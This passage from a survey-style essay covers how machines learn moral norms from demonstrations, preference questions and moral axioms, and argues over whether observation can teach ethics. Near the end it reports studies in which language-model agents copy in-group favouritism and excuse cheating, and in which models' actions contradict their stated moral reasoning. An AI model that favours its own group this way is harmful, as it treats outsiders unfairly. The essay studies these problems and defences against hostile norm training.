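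Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads in their network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort looks like one who also cares a little about fuel. More demonstrations on the same roads could not have helped, because the learner already had each driver's complete policy. A new road that was fast but used a lot of fuel might have helped, and it is also where the learner would be most likely to choose wrongly for the driver. The firefighters were probably easier to learn from for another reason. They chose partly at random but took better actions more often, so the frequencies of their choices indicated how much better each action was, whereas the drivers always took the best route, even if it was only slightly better than the others.

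When a learner watches several people, their priorities may also differ. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) sorted travellers into three groups by their choices. The largest, with about 262 people, gave comfort 92% of the weight, while about 88 people cared mainly about time and 38 about cost. One set of weights for everybody would describe many of them badly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate such differences from prohibitions that everyone shares. Its learner received 20 unlabelled demonstrations from two types of simulated walker, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither type could enter water. The learner alternated between estimating which type had produced each demonstration and fitting each type's weights, and it added shared prohibitions one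 at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's method does. It correctly ruled out the water, but also some harmless cells that no walker had happened to visit.

### Posing dilemmas

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could construct new moral dilemmas and ask the demonstrator to resolve them. Because the norms are explicit formulas, the learner could even invent worlds with "bizarre dynamics". For example, if the demonstrator's behaviour implies that the ratio of two weights is between 0 and 1.82, the learner can describe a conflict in which the right choice changes at 0.91. Either answer halves the range, so seven such questions would narrow it to about 0.014.

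Theory supports this idea. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. The first is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an agent does in any environment, so it doesn't matter which version the learner finds. The second is that other reward functions can lead to the same behaviour only in the particular environment where the agent acted. A learner can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments if it can freely choose how actions lead from state to state and then see the agent's best policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that, like the firefighters, choose partly at random. They prove that two sufficiently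 different environments, or the same environment under two discount factors, can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

A robot can learn people's values by showing them alternatives on a screen instead of making real changes to their house, which few people would allow. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach in a simulated emergency, where an agent had 75 steps to fight a fire and escort six lost people. The agent already had a reward for fighting the fire, and it learned a second reward, for helping people, from 50 demonstrations. It then asked 25 questions about which of two courses of action was better, looking for pairs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining possible weightings of the two rewards.

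The simulated respondent always preferred to save more people and considered the fire only to break ties. After the 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. A method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 questions. The comparison is somewhat unequal because that method had neither the demonstrations nor the reward for firefighting, but it suggests that a learner that already knows the norms needs few questions to learn how to balance them. Choosing the questions carefully also mattered, since 50 randomly chosen questions in a second simulated task gave a slightly worse result than 25 carefully chosen ones.

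*CRED* (2026) designs new environments as well as comparisons, and it includes a study with real people. Participants chose between pairs of robot paths, for instance across a table with fruit, accessories and electronics. The study specified that they should prefer paths that kept away from the electronics. This is a reasonable way to check whether the method recovers a known priority, but it provides little evidence about how consistently people express their own priorities.

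### Mistakes, lapses and changes of mind

A demonstrator may also choose badly. Someone who shouts across the room during a phone call may think the message is more important than the call, or may just be tired and regret it a minute later, and the recorded behavior is the same in both cases. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because it treats every action the demonstrator took at least once as permissible, regardless of how often they took it. If someone in the same situation stops vacuuming 99 times and carries on once, the algorithm treats the two actions as equally likely.

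Counting frequencies would reduce the effect of rare slips, but not of lapses that are common because people are often under pressure when norms conflict. If a person usually gives in to the more insistent demand when rushed, more demonstrations will make the learner more certain of the wrong weights. Asking people about dilemmas when they are calm avoids some of this, as does learning from expert verdicts, which the Andersons used for their medical system.

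Answers people give calmly are not always stable either. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, they repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On cases that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. They changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so most of the variation was not careless clicking, and asking people to confirm their answers caught very little of it.

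This is a problem for a learner that halves the range with each answer, because its most informative questions offer two options that the person values almost equally, and these are likely to be the hardest to answer. If each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong, all seven would be right only 32% of the time (0.85⁷), and a learner that never reconsidered would usually end up in the wrong range. A Bayesian learner can recover from a wrong answer because it makes weights less probable instead of ruling them out. In Peschl and colleagues' simulations, replacing 10% of the answers with random ones made the results considerably worse, but carefully chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with no random answers.

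Random answers are easier to handle, however, than changing priorities or a wrong assumption about how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both of these harder cases in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When priorities changed drastically partway through the questions and the cases had many features, choosing questions carefully worked no better than asking at random, and sometimes worse, because the learner relied on answers that no longer applied. Careful choice also lost its advantage when the learner assumed that people weigh features against each other but the person decided in a very different way. This might happen with somebody who ranks norms strictly, or who stops caring about dirt above a certain level of noise.

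Some errors matter more than others. If someone wavers because two options seem almost equally bad, a learner that picks the wrong one does not do much worse by that person's standards. Consistent lapses under pressure can shift the learned weights much further, and the learner will then be wrong in conflicts that the person would have found easy when calm.

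## When the demonstrated norm is a bad one

Even a learner that recovered everyone's calm and considered priorities would know only what people value, and people sometimes value the wrong things. What people do, what they think others should do, and what they ought to do can all differ. An observer can learn what a community does and demands, and norms learned this way are descriptive. A norm is justified if people ought to follow it, whatever they do or demand.

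### The argument against learning ethics from demonstrations

Several researchers have argued that watching people can't teach a machine ethics. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Watching people, including how they react to one another, supports claims about what they do and what they think others should do.
2. Such claims never establish on their own what anyone ought to do.
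3. An agent that follows whatever norms it infers will follow unjust or mistaken ones wherever they prevail.
4. So observation alone cannot make an agent ethical.

The second premise goes back to David Hume. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adopts a modest version, which holds that no valid argument goes from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) infers that IRL alone cannot yield genuine ethical principles, and raises the same objection to hybrid designs in which a machine learns its ethical norms from experience. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that more data would not help, because the gap is between what people chose and what they ought to have chosen.

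Taken literally, the premise only covers valid deduction, and evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. If most people who have thought hard about a moral question agree, that may be some evidence for their answer. But this assumes that people tend to be right about such questions, which watching them cannot confirm. Olson contrasts this with ordinary facts. An agent that has heard that the moon is made of cheese can check with instruments, but no instrument detects whether an act is wrong.

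One could also close the gap by adding a moral premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". This would make the argument valid, but *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment* points out that anyone who observes people will see both good and bad behaviour. The premise is too strong because it would require machines to copy the bad behaviour too.

An agent that only observes might still behave well in a decent community. Olson replies that it would merely be lucky, like a gullible man who believes his friends when they joke that the moon is made of cheese, and turns out to be right. The agent would have believed the opposite if the people around it had said so.

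### An unfair seating rule

Suppose that on a town's buses, people from the hill district may sit only at the back, and other passengers shout at anyone who breaks the rule. A learner will easily discover this rule. If a hill passenger stands beside an empty front seat with probability 0.9 under the rule and 0.1 without it, each observation of this behavior multiplies the odds of the rule by nine. Three such observations raise the learner's probability for the rule from 0.05 to about 0.97. Unjust norms may be unusually easy to infer, because few people would put up with them voluntarily.

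The first premise therefore holds here, with the qualification that the hill passengers comply but may not think anyone should. A learner will miss this if it treats all compliance as agreement, or reports only that "the community" demands the rule.

The third premise is true of a robot conductor that enforces every norm it infers, since it would send hill passengers to the back. But a robot can infer a norm without adopting it, and could use the same knowledge to warn a visitor about the shouting. The danger comes from designs that turn descriptive norms directly into goals.

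Many current AI agents seem to copy unfair conduct. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned language-model agents to groups with arbitrary names and gave each agent a scripted history of ten rounds in which everyone had divided points. The agent then had ten points to keep or share between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The table shows how many more points the agent gave on average to the member of its own group.

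| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

All 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models shifted in the direction of the history, though some only slightly. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the agents created their own history, so its fairness had depended on seeing others be fair. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own, so a model need not follow every norm it observes.

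Agents may favour their own group partly to repay it, because a group that favours itself has also been generous to them. When Chen scripted a stingy member of the agent's own group and a generous outsider, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider. But in the societies that created their own history, 13 of the 15 also favoured strangers who shared only their group's label.

The group's attitude also affected whether the agents condemned cheating. For most models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow a group member who cheated. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share who disavowed the cheater fell by 56 to 81 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3. It also fell, though by less, when the group condemned the cheater, perhaps because the agents saw no need to repeat the criticism.

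### A norm that most people privately reject

Suppose nobody at a firm's dinners leaves before the director. Almost everyone hates this, but each guest thinks the others approve, so each frowns at anyone who tries to leave early. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

The first premise needs weakening here. Observation shows that the guests stay and publicly demand that others stay, but it misleads a learner about what they think. The learner could correct the mistake by surveying them anonymously. On the bus, by contrast, many passengers sincerely support the rule, so better information about their opinions would only confirm that support. Anonymous answers would not prove the dinner norm unjustified, since people can dislike a rule they have good reason to keep, but these guests have no such reason.

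A robot waiter that learned to frown at guests who leave early would make matters worse, because each guest would take the frown as further evidence that others approve of the norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* conjectures that newcomers adopt a population's norms and that populations tend to maintain them, and argues that only collective action can change them. If so, adding many machines that follow a community's norms might make it harder for the community to drop a norm that hardly anyone wants.

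### Conventional and critical morality

A conventionalist about morality would reject the second premise, because on this view a community's norms determine what its members ought to do, and enough facts about those norms would settle the question. The view explains why obligations vary so much between places, and it needs no moral facts beyond social ones. But it has difficulty with the first hill passenger who sits at the front in protest, because it implies that she is wrong until enough people agree with her. A conventionalist can reply that she is appealing to the town's norms of fairness.

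On a critical view, some moral standards hold regardless of what a community thinks, so the protester can be right from the start. Olson takes this view for granted and doubts that ethics has much to offer anyone who rejects it. The difficulty with this view is explaining how anyone knows what these standards are and why others should accept one person's list.

Psychologists have found that people, including young children, tend to treat hitting as wrong even if an authority permits it, but accept eating with one's fingers if an authority permits it. This suggests that people distinguish morality from convention. The finding does not show that the critical view is true, since a community could teach its children to draw that distinction.

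### What observation can still provide

One reply to the argument is that a learner can observe much more than behaviour. In *NormGym*, penalties taught the models far more than other agents' compliance did. On the bus, though, a penalty shows only that people demand the rule, so the reasons they give are more useful. If the same passengers say in every other queue that whoever arrives first should choose first, a learner can notice that the seating rule contradicts a principle they already accept. It can then criticise the rule without any outside standard. But it still can't tell whether to give up the rule or the principle, and the town could become consistent by treating hill people badly in every queue.

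Language models are trained on a great deal of moral reasoning and reproduce it fluently. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas. The responses overwhelmingly matched the two highest stages, which appeal to principles beyond convention, whereas most human adults reason at the stage below. Yet some models systematically chose actions that did not fit their justifications. A principled explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to enforce the seating rule.

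Another reply is that following harmless local norms has value of its own. A guest who takes off his shoes shows respect for his hosts, whether or not shoes do any damage. Wynn and colleagues say that even silly rules play an important role in stabilising social order. A plausible reason is that they let newcomers see, without giving up much, that people enforce rules in general. This favours learning descriptive norms, but in the town with the buses, the habit of enforcing dress codes may also help keep the seating rule in place.

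This second reply amounts to a more modest moral premise, that an agent should follow local norms unless following them would be wrong. That seems much easier to accept than "machines ought to have our values", but the agent then needs some way to recognise when following a norm would be wrong.

### Checking learned norms against moral axioms

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes to recognise wrongs by proof. The norm grounding problem is the task of justifying a norm learned from others by deriving it from a basic moral principle, or from a norm the agent has already justified. In the notation of Olson's later dissertation, the agent looks for a proof that

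{M} ∪ B ⊢ N,

where M is a moral axiom, B is the agent's background knowledge, N is the norm, and ⊢ means "proves". If M is "harming someone is impermissible" and B includes "driving drunk harms people", then N can be "driving drunk is impermissible". In a video game, where driving drunk harms nobody, the proof fails.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a learner that learns from statements about what people should do instead of from watching them. If it can prove a verdict from its moral axioms, it adopts that verdict, however many people say otherwise. If it can't, it accepts what people tell it. It therefore keeps what a population thinks people should do separate from its own conclusions about what they should do.

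The proofs use deontic logic's principle of inheritance. The principle works in reverse for prohibitions, so anything that entails something forbidden is also forbidden. For example, if harming is forbidden and kicking a dog is a way of harming, then kicking a dog is forbidden.

Olson and Forbus tested the learner on 109 acts from studies of moral development. Of these, 34 were moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and 75 were breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. They trained it on an "Inverted World" in which every verdict was reversed, so that hitting people was obligatory. One version of the learner had no axioms, and the other had five: prohibitions on harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and an obligation to help.

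| Correct answers after hostile training | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases that fall under a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral cases that fall under the obligation to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions, counting the Inverted World's as correct | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The learner with axioms kept almost all its moral verdicts and still accepted nearly every strange convention. Its one mistake about conventions came from its knowledge base, which linked talking back to a teacher with harm. With the ordinary training data, both versions answered all 109 questions correctly.

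The zeros in the last column are unsurprising, because a learner with no other source of verdicts has to adopt its trainers' verdicts. The failures under the obligation to help are more informative. A general prohibition covers every specific way of breaking it, but a general duty to help does not entail a duty to help this injured person, so Olson and Forbus could not use it to block the lesson that one should not help the injured. They suggest adding more specific obligations, which would require anticipating more cases.

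The test also favoured the axioms somewhat. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral matter, Olson and Forbus relabelled the act to fit their principles, and they added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. The hostile trainers reversed verdicts but did not teach false facts. A cleverer attacker could teach the learner that kicking does not hurt dogs without contradicting the axiom against harm.

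Surgery also produces a contradiction. Curing a patient may require cutting, so by inheritance the duty to cure makes causing harm obligatory, which the axiom forbids. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions as a way to detect moral dilemmas, but detecting a dilemma is useful only if something else then resolves it. Olson later suggests treating the axioms as sources of reasons for and against an action and leaving the final judgment to a person. This resembles Ross's account, in which one duty can outweigh another.

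### Who chooses the axioms

Someone has to write the agent's axioms, and that person also learned morality somewhere. Olson raises the objection that following axioms because the programmers said so looks just as empirical as following the neighbours because they said so, and that the only difference is the programmers' higher status.

Olson answers that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook. In the dissertation, Olson adds that the people writing them should imagine themselves behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, choosing principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Someone who might live in the hill district would be unlikely to choose the seating rule. Olson admits that this may not fully defeat the objection.

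Abstract axioms make agreement easier, but they move much of the disagreement into the background knowledge. Defenders of the seating rule could accept that unfairness is wrong but deny that the rule is unfair. Olson and Forbus discuss a real example, the belief among some Brahmins that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They want their system to reject this as a moral prohibition, while allowing that it may be a convention. Yet the believers accept the axiom against harm and disagree about what happens to souls.

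The same protection would apply to bad axioms. If supporters of the seating rule wrote "mixing the districts is impermissible" into the system, no amount of testimony from hill passengers would change its verdict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes the technical task of aligning a machine with principles from the task of choosing those principles. Olson and Forbus made progress on the technical task, which makes the choice of principles matter more.

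### Building principles into learning agents

Other researchers use ethical principles to shape what agents learn. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) warn that agents risk perpetuating unethical norms if they learn from existing behaviour without evaluating it. Their agents follow Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. An agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 when its action improves the lowest well-being in the group, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but did not.

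In one simulation, four agents each had an allotment with a different supply of berries and could throw berries to one another. Agents with the principle more often developed norms of sharing, such as throwing berries to a neighbour in need when they were healthy themselves. Compared with agents that received rewards for sharing but lacked the principle, they halved inequality in well-being, from 0.20 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality. The lowest well-being, measured in days an agent could survive, rose from 7.18 to 10.82. This improvement is to be expected, since the agents received rewards for it. The rise in total well-being, from 51.5 to 59.8, is more interesting. The worst-off agent's berry consumption did not increase significantly.

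Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, then combined four principles: egoism, utilitarianism (maximise the total), maximin, and egalitarianism (make shares equal). For egoism, the agents pursue their ordinary rewards, to which they add the average of the other three principles' evaluations of each action. In a new simulation, each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were scarce. The table shows preliminary averages over 1,000 runs.

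| Principle | Inequality | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| All four | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The combination of principles did well on every measure, though some differences were tiny. Agents following a single principle did not always achieve its aim. Maximin agents left the worst-off agent barely better off than egoists did, and utilitarians produced a smaller total than maximin agents. Choosing a good principle therefore does not guarantee the intended outcome, at least when each agent applies it one action at a time.

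Averaging the verdicts also gives each principle equal weight, which is a moral decision that needs justifying. The agents could see everyone's well-being directly, whereas a robot on the bus would have to work out who was badly off. Neither simulation began with an established bad norm, so neither tested whether a built-in concern for the worst off would lead an agent to abandon the seating rule while the other passengers shouted at it.
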